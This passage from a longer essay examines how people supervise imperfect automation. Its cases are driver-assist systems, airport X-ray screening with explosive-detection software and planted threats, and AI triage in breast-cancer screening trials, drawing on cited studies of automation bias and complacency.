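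Emergency braking reverses the roles of Level 2. The person drives, and the machine watches for a rare event, which it can do for hours without a drop in performance. Because it seldom acts, the driver has little chance to get used to relying on it. This is an argument for automating the watching and leaving the work to the person, at least where the machine can't do the whole job safely.

IIHS staff have recently given slightly different accounts of Level 2's benefits. Jessica Jermakian, who leads the institute's vehicle research, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026) that "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology", referring to adaptive cruise control and lane centring. She added that people were more likely to be distracted when using it. A month later, Harkey told WTOP in *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete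 safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he too worried about distraction. Neither gave figures, so Cicchino's conclusion still seems the safest.

### Cameras that watch the driver

If the driver's only job at Level 2 is to supervise, a carmaker can at least check that she is doing it. A camera can do this even on a straight road, where shared steering gives her little to do. It also measures where she is looking, while a steering wheel sensor can detect only that something is turning the wheel.

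Some of the faults in BlueCruise's camera system look fixable. NTSB recommended that Ford make the system add up short distractions over a longer period, which would catch a driver who keeps glancing at a screen. It also wanted the camera to detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it. In March 2026, NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The journalist David Shepardson reported that NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise under way. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

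The evidence that reminders keep drivers attentive is less encouraging. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes an on-road study of a system that required hands on the wheel. Software updates during the study improved the system's lane centring and then its attention reminders, so the researchers compared drivers who had used three different versions. All three groups, including the one with the improved reminders, did distracting things such as eating and grooming. The study can't show how much the better reminders helped, because the researchers didn't assign drivers to the versions at random and recruited people who drove on highways more often for the last group.

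Drivers may also come to rely on the warnings. If the car always warns a driver when she has looked away for too long, she has less reason to keep track herself, and she may learn to look up just often enough to avoid a warning. Stricter camera monitoring would make this harder, but it would also interrupt attentive drivers more often, and they might then ignore the warnings or stop using the system.

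Even a perfect camera could only show where a driver was looking. Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments opened the right readings and still didn't take in what they showed. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Level 2 driving by Victor and colleagues whose subtitle, "Incorrect prediction despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel", describes a similar problem. Catch trials could test whether drivers take in what they look at, but placing a stopped car on a highway for a test would be unsafe.

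## Airport X-ray screening with automatic detection and planted threats

Airports can run catch trials safely because a planted bomb can be a picture added to an X-ray image. They also divide the inspection of each bag between a person and a machine, and researchers have tested this division with professional staff.

At a checkpoint, a security officer called a screener looks at an X-ray image of each cabin bag and decides whether to let it through. Many airports give her 15 seconds to do this. If she isn't satisfied, the bag goes to secondary search, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosives.

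Screeners look for guns, knives and explosives. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, and trained screeners are good at recognising these parts. A bare explosive is only the charge, which often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Someone could carry it through the checkpoint and add the other parts later.

Software can recognise explosives by their material. This suggests a split by step, in which the software looks for explosives and the screener looks for guns, knives and other items. But the software misses some bombs that a person would spot, so the screener also has to look for complete bombs.

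### Two ways to handle an alarm

When the software finds something suspicious, an airport can handle the alarm in two ways. With on-screen alarm resolution, the software draws a red frame around the suspicious area and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search. With automated decision, the alarm sends the bag to secondary search whatever the screener thinks.

On-screen resolution is a form of supplementary use, because the screener and the software both judge whether the bag contains explosives. Automated decision is closer to complementary allocation. It also resembles ACC's accept-only rule, since the software can send a bag to be searched but can't clear one. The screener still inspects the bags that raise no alarm, and a false alarm delays a passenger by only a few minutes.

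*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both designs with screening without software, in two experiments with screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the software helped them only with bare explosives. It made screeners with less than a year on the job much better at finding both. Automated decision gave the best detection overall but slightly more false alarms, which the researchers thought a working checkpoint could handle.

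Earlier simulator research suggested that people are more vulnerable to failures when a machine chooses actions for them. Here, letting the machine make the final decision improved the results, probably because its decision was final only when it called for a search.

### Why screeners dismissed correct alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, looked more closely at on-screen resolution. They had 122 screeners search simulated bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, each using one of three versions of the detection software. The first was like the systems then in use, the second raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives, and the third was the first version switched on for only a quarter of the bags.

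CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre that studies airport security, gives the main figures.

| Software | Explosives it marked | Harmless bags it marked | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like current systems | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

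With the first version, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. If 100 bags each contained a bare explosive, the software would mark about 86 and screeners would dismiss roughly 43 of those, leaving about 43 for secondary search. With automated decision, all 86 would be searched. The second version would send 60 bags to search under automated decision, so software that finds fewer explosives could still stop more of them if screeners couldn't overrule it.

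Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones. The screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the false alarms, which reduced needless searches. But they accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were right, which is a poor rule when a needless search takes minutes and a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft.

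The problem could be worse at a real checkpoint, where explosives are rarer. If the software marks a share h of explosives and a share f of harmless bags, and explosives are in a share p of all bags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

For 30% of alarms from the first version of the software to be correct, roughly 9% of the experiment's bags must have contained explosives. CASRA put the share at checkpoints between 1% and 2%, including simulated explosives that airports plant as tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the same software's alarms would be correct. If screeners accepted alarms only as often as the alarms were correct, they would dismiss more than 90% of them.

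These results limit the case for less reliable automation, which is that people won't trust it blindly. The screeners didn't blindly trust software that marked one harmless bag in five, but they found bare explosives hard to judge, so their distrust led them to reject many correct alarms. Distrust did much less harm with complete bombs. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of these, even with software that marked only 21% of them. A tool that errs often is therefore safest where people need it least because they can do the task well without it.

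The kind of error the software makes also affects how a screener uses it. She has good reason to keep looking for herself if it often misses bombs, but she learns to discount it if it often raises false alarms.

### How a false alarm can hide a knife

Having software search for explosives while the screener searches for other items assumes that the software doesn't interfere with the screener's search. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They analysed results from 99 screeners, who each inspected 534 images. The software correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms.

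One group of screeners got wrong alarms only on harmless bags, another only on bags with a gun or knife outside the red frame, and a third on both kinds. The second and third groups missed more knives than the first, a difference of about 8%. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear.

The researchers suggest that a red frame in the wrong place may cause screeners to stop searching the rest of the image. A mistake in the software's separate job made screeners worse at their own. This experimental result supports the objection that automating one part of a decision can make people worse at the parts they keep.

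Huegli and colleagues also argued that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. The results partly support this. The screeners rejected many wrong alarms, and they found at least 90% of the bombs in every group, although the software marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the software missed. But people can distrust a red frame and still spend their 15 seconds looking at it instead of the rest of the image.

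Airports could deal with this by changing their instructions. Hügli and Schwaninger (2025), in *Effects of False Alarms and Miscues of Explosive Detection Systems*, recommend telling screeners to inspect the whole image after every alarm. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search. The search would reveal a hidden knife only if the second screener opened the bag, because a test for traces of explosives wouldn't find it.

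Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-wrote all of these studies, and the 2025 experiment used CASRA's images and simulator. The main results are consistent, but a test by a separate group at a working checkpoint would make the case for automated decision much stronger.

### Why people miss rare targets

Screeners are also more likely to miss threats when threats are rare, a problem that software does not cause. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe's group got a similar result with realistic X-ray images of baggage. People missed 20% of threats when threats appeared in half of the bags, and 46% when they appeared in 2%.

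One reason is that people demand stronger evidence when they don't expect to find anything. In signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on uncertain evidence, someone who wants to keep the cost of mistakes low should report a threat only if the evidence favours it by more than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The share of bags that contain a threat is p. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence for a threat has to be stronger than 1 to 1 to justify reporting one when p is 50%, but stronger than 99 to 1 when p is 1%. Demanding more evidence when threats are rare is therefore sensible for someone who just wants to be right as often as possible. It's a bad policy at an airport, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

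People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and were quicker to answer that nothing was there. Speed alone doesn't seem to explain the misses. In a baggage experiment where 98% of bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms, as the theory predicts, but they weren't any faster to say that they had found something (abstract reproduced in Schneier (2010), *The Limits of Visual Inspection*).

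Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave new screeners five sets of bags, with threats rare in all but the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better in the fourth set and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

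*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find rare targets. In that one, the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms.

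### What planted threats do for detection

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether she caught it. With these images included, 2% to 4% of bags appear to contain a forbidden item.

Airports use planted threats to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they do. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who catches too few planted threats has to take more training and pass a test before returning to work.

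The evidence that rare targets are hard to find is stronger than the evidence that planting threats solves the problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) argue that frequent feedback should improve motivation and therefore detection, but their study measured how realistic the images were. Experiments by Wolfe's group support the general idea, but the bursts of images that helped contained many more threats than images at a checkpoint do. In the 2007 experiment, people missed nearly half of the threats at the low rate, when 2% of images contained one.

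Screeners do much better than that with planted images. They caught 88% at the airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues collected their images. Professional training and regular feedback could explain some of the difference, but some planted threats are unusually easy to spot. Screeners judged that 34% of the images either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%). A screener who learns to recognise badly made images could get a high score without getting better at finding real weapons.

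The choice of planted threats probably matters as well. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Results from a game may not apply to airport screening, and the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, if people adjust to how often each kind of item appears, planting the same few guns every day may not help a screener notice an unusual bomb.

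An airport could test the system by giving a random half of its screeners a short burst of planted threats before each shift. Undercover testers could then bring real knives and imitation bombs through the checkpoint, and the airport could compare how many each group found. It would also have to count the harmless bags each group sent for a search.

### Whether catch trials work by reducing trust

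Another explanation, from the 2019 proposal, is that catch trials work by making a reliable system seem less reliable to the operator. On this view, they would be a form of less reliable automation with staged failures.

This explanation doesn't fit threat image projection well. Airports can use it on X-ray machines without detection software, where the screener has no automatic result to distrust. Projection changes how often she sees a threat, and she learns from the feedback that the threat was fictional. The people in the 2005 experiment had no machine to help them either, yet they found more targets when targets were more common.

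Planted threats might even make screeners trust detection software more at airports that have it. If the software marks the planted explosives, a larger share of its alarms will be correct, so screeners will have more reason to take them seriously. The effect would be small at current planting rates. With the first version of the software in the 2020 experiment, nearly 19% of bags would have to contain explosives for half of the alarms to be correct.

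The researchers' explanation is more plausible when an organisation plants mistakes in the machine's own output. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had seen their aid fail at the start were less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis at the end. Seeing the failure may have lowered their trust or just shown them what an error looked like. People can also trust a tool equally but use it differently. Huegli and colleagues' three groups rated the software about equally trustworthy, but one group accepted fewer of its wrong alarms.

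Planted mistakes have an advantage over a worse tool because the organisation knows where they are and can remove them. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and its supervisor catches 30, leaving 70. If the organisation plants another 200 errors and she then catches 60% of all errors, only 40 real ones remain. A worse tool would have added 200 real errors to improve her attention by the same amount.

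She might also start to doubt correct results. If she wrongly changed 0.4% of them instead of 0.1%, she would get about 30 more cases wrong, which would cancel the gain. For a screener, those extra mistakes would mean needless bag searches, which an airport can tolerate much more easily than missed bombs.

Direct evidence on catch trials is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested them in breast screening, a different kind of visual search, and found that they didn't help people find a larger share of cancers than double screening did. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so catch trials could still be better than nothing, but an organisation shouldn't assume that they can replace a second screener.

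### CT scanners and newer detection software

Newer checkpoints use computed tomography (CT), which produces a three-dimensional image that a screener can rotate. Airports with modern detection software can let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to search.

CASRA reported in 2021 that some older types of scanner already marked more than 80% of explosives and fewer than 10% of harmless bags. Airports and manufacturers expected CT systems to mark fewer than 5% of harmless bags in the near future. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues still wrote that this could happen soon.

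Even then, most alarms would be false. If software marked 80% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags, and 1% to 2% of bags contained real or simulated explosives, only about 14% to 25% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the software could mark at most about 0.8% to 1.6% of harmless bags. CASRA advises airports to tell screeners to send every marked bag on whenever fewer than half of the alarms are correct, so its advice would still apply to CT.

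A lower false-alarm rate makes the advice easier to follow. Computer simulations suggest that a checkpoint can search 5% of bags without more staff, but that searching 20% would be impractical. According to CASRA, airports in most countries that used the software had chosen automated decision by 2021. Huegli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some countries still used on-screen resolution because too many false alarms can slow a checkpoint down.

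Automation goes further with hold baggage than at cabin checkpoints, where someone still looks at every bag. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026) describes a system in which software examines hold bags first and screeners inspect only those that raise an alarm. This divides the work by case, so if the software misses a bomb, no screener sees the image.

That could change as software improves, because programs that recognise guns and knives by their shape are also becoming available, according to CASRA. If one program marked 5% of harmless bags for explosives and another independently marked 5% for weapons, nearly 10% would need a search, about twice the share that was manageable in the simulations. Screeners would be left to find only the threats that both programs had missed. These would be even rarer than the threats they look for now, so an airport would need to plant examples of them for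 its screeners to get any practice.

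## Breast-cancer screening with software that sorts the scans

Radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, also search for rare targets, since fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting or another reader usually settles the matter, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. The programme may then recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy.

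Double reading takes a lot of time in countries already short of radiologists, and it still misses many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

Researchers have tested three ways of using software to help read breast-cancer scans. In the first, the software sorts the scans so that low-risk ones get one reader and high-risk ones get two. In the second, it clears the low-risk scans and nobody reads them. In the third, it labels some scans as normal and warns a radiologist who dismisses a very suspicious one. A programme using the third design could automatically clear the scans labelled normal, but in the main study of this design, radiologists still read them.

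### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of the first design within Sweden's national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two.

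An analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*). Radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

The table shows the results for the whole trial. The numbers of cancers found come from Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026), and the numbers of readings come from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The other figures come from the final report by Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

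| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly clears, stayed about the same, so false alarms did not noticeably increase.

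The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers wanted to show that AI-supported screening didn't increase these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it didn't establish the claim in AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%".

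Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity in the AI group was therefore 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. The improvement in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been about 33 fewer. So most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms.

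Finding a cancer one screening earlier can save a life, but treating a cancer that would never have caused harm doesn't help the patient. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit. It may be, but one would also expect more small tumours that haven't spread if screening were picking up harmless cancers. The interval cancers give some more support for a real benefit, because 38 in the AI group had reached at least the second of four size categories, compared with 48 in the other group. The trial didn't test whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

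MASAI also reduced the number of readers for most scans while giving the remaining readers marks to look at, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two changes. The marks may have helped readers find the extra cancers, while the loss of a second reader may have led to a few being missed. The trial does show that one radiologist with this software did at least as well on most scans as two without it. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

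### The German study

The PRAIM study tested the third design on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software labelled about 57% of the scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read the scan without any marks. If she judged it normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and she had to keep or change her decision.

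Two radiologists read each scan, and the researchers counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of the two had used the software. The adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

PRAIM wasn't randomised, so its results are less certain than MASAI's. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" label in their worklist before choosing. Some read the normal scans with the software and then switched back to their usual program for the others, which left a higher share of cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan and instead gave the most weight to scans that were equally likely to have ended up in either group. This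 made a big difference to the recall rate, which before the adjustment was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

Most of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the comparison group. The difference in invasive cancers, 5.2 versus 4.8 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

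The safety net gave 2,233 warnings. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nearly 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Like the airport screeners who resolved alarms on screen, the radiologists rejected about half of the warnings. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should show how many of the rejected warnings were right.

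### How sorting changes the readers' work

Sorting the scans changes how often a radiologist sees a cancer. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software sets aside half of the scans, including 2 of the cancers. The radiologist reads the other 5,000, which include 58 cancers, and so sees a cancer about once in every 86 scans instead of once in every 167.

If the software sets aside a share s of all scans, and these contain a share m of the cancers, the cancer rate in the remaining pile rises by a factor of

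(1 − m) / (1 − s).

In the example, this is about 1.9. In PRAIM, the scans labelled normal contained 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found, so the cancer rate among the other scans was about 2.3 times the overall rate.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a higher cancer rate should help readers stay alert, but the effect of sorting alone is probably small. Cancers would still appear in only about 1% of the remaining scans, and in the laboratory, people missed nearly half of the threats when 2% of bags contained one. To raise the cancer rate to 10%, the software would have to remove about 94% of the scans while still setting aside only 2 cancers. Sorting may help more in practice by halving the number of scans radiologists read, so they can spend longer on each one.

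Sorting has the opposite effect on the pile that the software sets aside. If one radiologist reads those 5,000 scans, she'll see a cancer in only one of every 2,500. This is much like the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people couldn't do. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans labelled normal, about one in 7,700. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for these scans, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a label nor a warning.

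Radiologists in the AI group may have missed some cancers as a result. In the comparison group, the software rated fewer scans normal (107,164), but radiologists found 25 cancers in them, nearly twice the AI group's rate. With only 45 cancers across both groups, the difference could be due to chance, or the radiologists in the two groups may have worked differently. The AI group's recall rate for these scans was also slightly higher (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which counts against the idea that the label simply led radiologists to pass scans without careful review.

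### Scans that nobody reads

If readers are unlikely to find much in the low-risk pile, a programme could stop reading it. PRAIM gives some idea of the consequences. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans were labelled "normal" and found 20 cancers among them, or about one for every 95 recalls. For all other scans, they found about one for every six. Reading the normal pile therefore corrected 20 of the software's errors and caused nearly 1,900 needless recalls. A missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall, so these counts don't settle whether to stop reading the pile, but they do show the burden of supervising software that is nearly always right.

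Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate 15% lower.

The newest trial of this design is AITIC, in Córdoba, Spain. Its results were published in March 2026. The researchers compared standard double reading with a method in which the software cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. They evaluated both methods on the same 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second method cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

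That is about 220 extra recalls for 31 extra cancers, or one cancer for every seven recalls, roughly the same yield as under double reading. If the readers had only become quicker to recall women because cancer was more common in their pile, the extra recalls would probably have found fewer cancers. The software's support also seems to have helped them. The whole gain came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a newer technique that takes images from several angles, neither rate changed much.

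Radiologists also read every scan in AITIC in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone, and the researchers could identify 11 cancers that the AI method missed. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares this with 54 cancers missed without AI. The two counts differ by 43, which is hard to reconcile with the detection rates, which imply a difference of about 31. Cancers that both methods missed may not appear in either count.

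A more basic problem with this comparison is that much of the AI method's advantage came from the scans that radiologists did read, with the software's help. A hospital could give them the same help and still have them read everything. To decide whether to leave scans unread, it needs to know how many cancers those scans contain and what else radiologists could do with the time saved. PRAIM has the same problem, because the 204 cancers found after warnings don't show whether it's safe to ignore the scans labelled normal.

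Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that, in a Norwegian study of 30,724 past scans, sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have reduced reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That is between one and two of every 60 cancers.

Large public programmes have so far kept a person reading every scan. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reported in January 2026 that BreastScreen NSW in Australia would replace one of the two initial radiologists with software for women having their first screening. In November, the NHS began inviting women to EDITH, a trial of nearly 700,000 women that will test whether most scans need only one specialist. The NHS's national cancer director promised that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist"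 (NHS England, *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that its software has neither US clearance nor European certification for use without a human reader.

### Who could catch the other two cancers

In the example, the software sets aside two cancers. If nobody reads those scans, the clinic can't catch the cancers. One of the women might notice a lump and see a doctor, or her next screening, three years later in England, might find the cancer. ACC's accept-only rule limits its software to errors that favour the claimant, but when software clears scans, its errors are missed cancers, which harm the patient.

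Spot checks would rarely help these two women. If radiologists read a random 500 of the 5,000 scans, they would have at best a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two cancers. Such checks could show whether the software was getting worse, but only over several years. A second program from another manufacturer could examine all 5,000 scans and send any it found suspicious to a radiologist. This would help only where the two programs made different mistakes, and it would add false alarms.

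A programme could learn more from each interval cancer by looking up the score the software gave the woman's last scan. It could also run old scans with known cancers through each new version of the software before using it, because the software changes over time. The PRAIM software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. The AITIC researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme leaves scans unread.

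### Suggestions that mislead radiologists

The software can still mislead a radiologist who reads the scan. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw each of the software's suggestions before giving their own rating. They often followed wrong suggestions, however experienced they were.

This risk is therefore greatest in designs that show the software's answer first, as MASAI's marks and PRAIM's "normal" label do. A missing mark or a wrong label could reassure a radiologist about a scan she would otherwise have questioned. Eisemann and colleagues write that the label "may exploit automation bias" by making needless recalls less likely, but the same bias could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer.

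PRAIM's safety net is less risky because the warning appears only after the radiologist has made her own judgement, and it can only push her towards a recall. If the warning is wrong, a healthy woman may have unnecessary tests.

The GEMINI study in Scotland did more to protect the readers' independence. As *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each scan and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the software's results. If they decided against a recall but the software had flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. This found 11 extra cancers among 10,889 women. But it saved no reading and added work for the senior readers, so it doesn't help a programme that is short of radiologists.

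Showing the same suggestion to both readers can also undermine double reading. If each reader independently misses 20% of cancers, both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time. But if a wrong "normal" label makes each reader miss half of the cancers it appears on, both will miss 25% of those, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. BreastScreen Victoria's *BRAIx* reports that automation bias can reduce accuracy, especially where several people read the scans. One solution would be to show the software's output to only one of the two readers. In PRAIM, this happened for 152,970 women because only one of their two radiologists had chosen to use the software.

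MASAI's results suggest that good software can do more good than harm even when it shows its marks first. The suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong far more often than a useful product's should be. Very experienced radiologists in that experiment rated 82% of mammograms correctly after a right suggestion and 46% after a wrong one. At those rates, a radiologist who would get 75% right on her own would get about 71% right if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and about 80% right if only 5% were.

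This assumes that she would follow the better software no more readily than the worse one. But she would probably come to trust the better software more over the years and catch fewer of its mistakes. Eisemann and colleagues point out that PRAIM's radiologists were still learning to use the software and may work with it differently as they get used to it.

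## Recruiters and caseworkers using imperfect algorithms

If people come to trust good software too much over the years, less reliable software might keep them thinking. But less reliable software is worth using only if their final decisions are also better.

### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people did two experiments on a flight simulation much like the one in the 1996 study of handing tasks back. In the first experiment, they had to steer and manage the fuel by hand while watching for engine faults that the automated system missed.

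*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what seems to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. In every block, the system corrected 14 faults (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels.

People with the alternating system soon noticed more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with a constant system did much worse, and the gap grew over the two hours. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-system group improved but never caught up. The researchers thought that someone who always finds a device in the same condition forms a fixed idea of it early on and stops questioning it.

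Whether the constant system corrected 14 faults or nine made no clear difference, which weakens the case for less reliable automation. If people notice the same share of errors either way, a system that misses seven faults leaves 3.5 times as many uncorrected as one that misses two.

The alternating system wasn't necessarily the best choice either. It missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, so someone who noticed 80% of them would leave about 0.9 uncorrected. The constant 87.5% system missed two per block, so a person using it could match this by noticing 55% of them. The researchers found that person and computer together did better with alternating reliability, but they seem to have compared it with the two constant systems combined.

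Having other tasks to do also contributed to the problem. In the 1993 paper's second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they noticed failures very well however reliable the system was. In the first experiment, the researchers had warned participants that the system was imperfect, but had also told them to focus on the steering and the fuel.

In 2004, two researchers at the University of Toronto repeated the experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. This time the level of reliability mattered: people with the constant 87.5% system noticed the fewest failures, while those with the constant 56.25% system did about as well as people whose system alternated. The researchers suspected that some unreported detail of the original procedure explained the different result, but each group also had only six people.

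Eye tracking showed that people with the most reliable system looked at the gauges less often than the other participants did. This gap widened for the first half-hour and then narrowed, whereas steadily growing complacency would be expected to keep widening it. The Toronto researchers also pointed out that a person who divides attention sensibly between three tasks will still miss some faults, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency.

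In another laboratory experiment, people used alarm systems that missed some faults and were about 69% to 94% reliable. They did best with the most reliable one. The least reliable alarm was still better than none, but people had to put more effort into monitoring and did worse at one of their other tasks.

### A model of effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua proposed an explanation for why a better tool might lead to worse decisions, and tested that explanation on professional recruiters.

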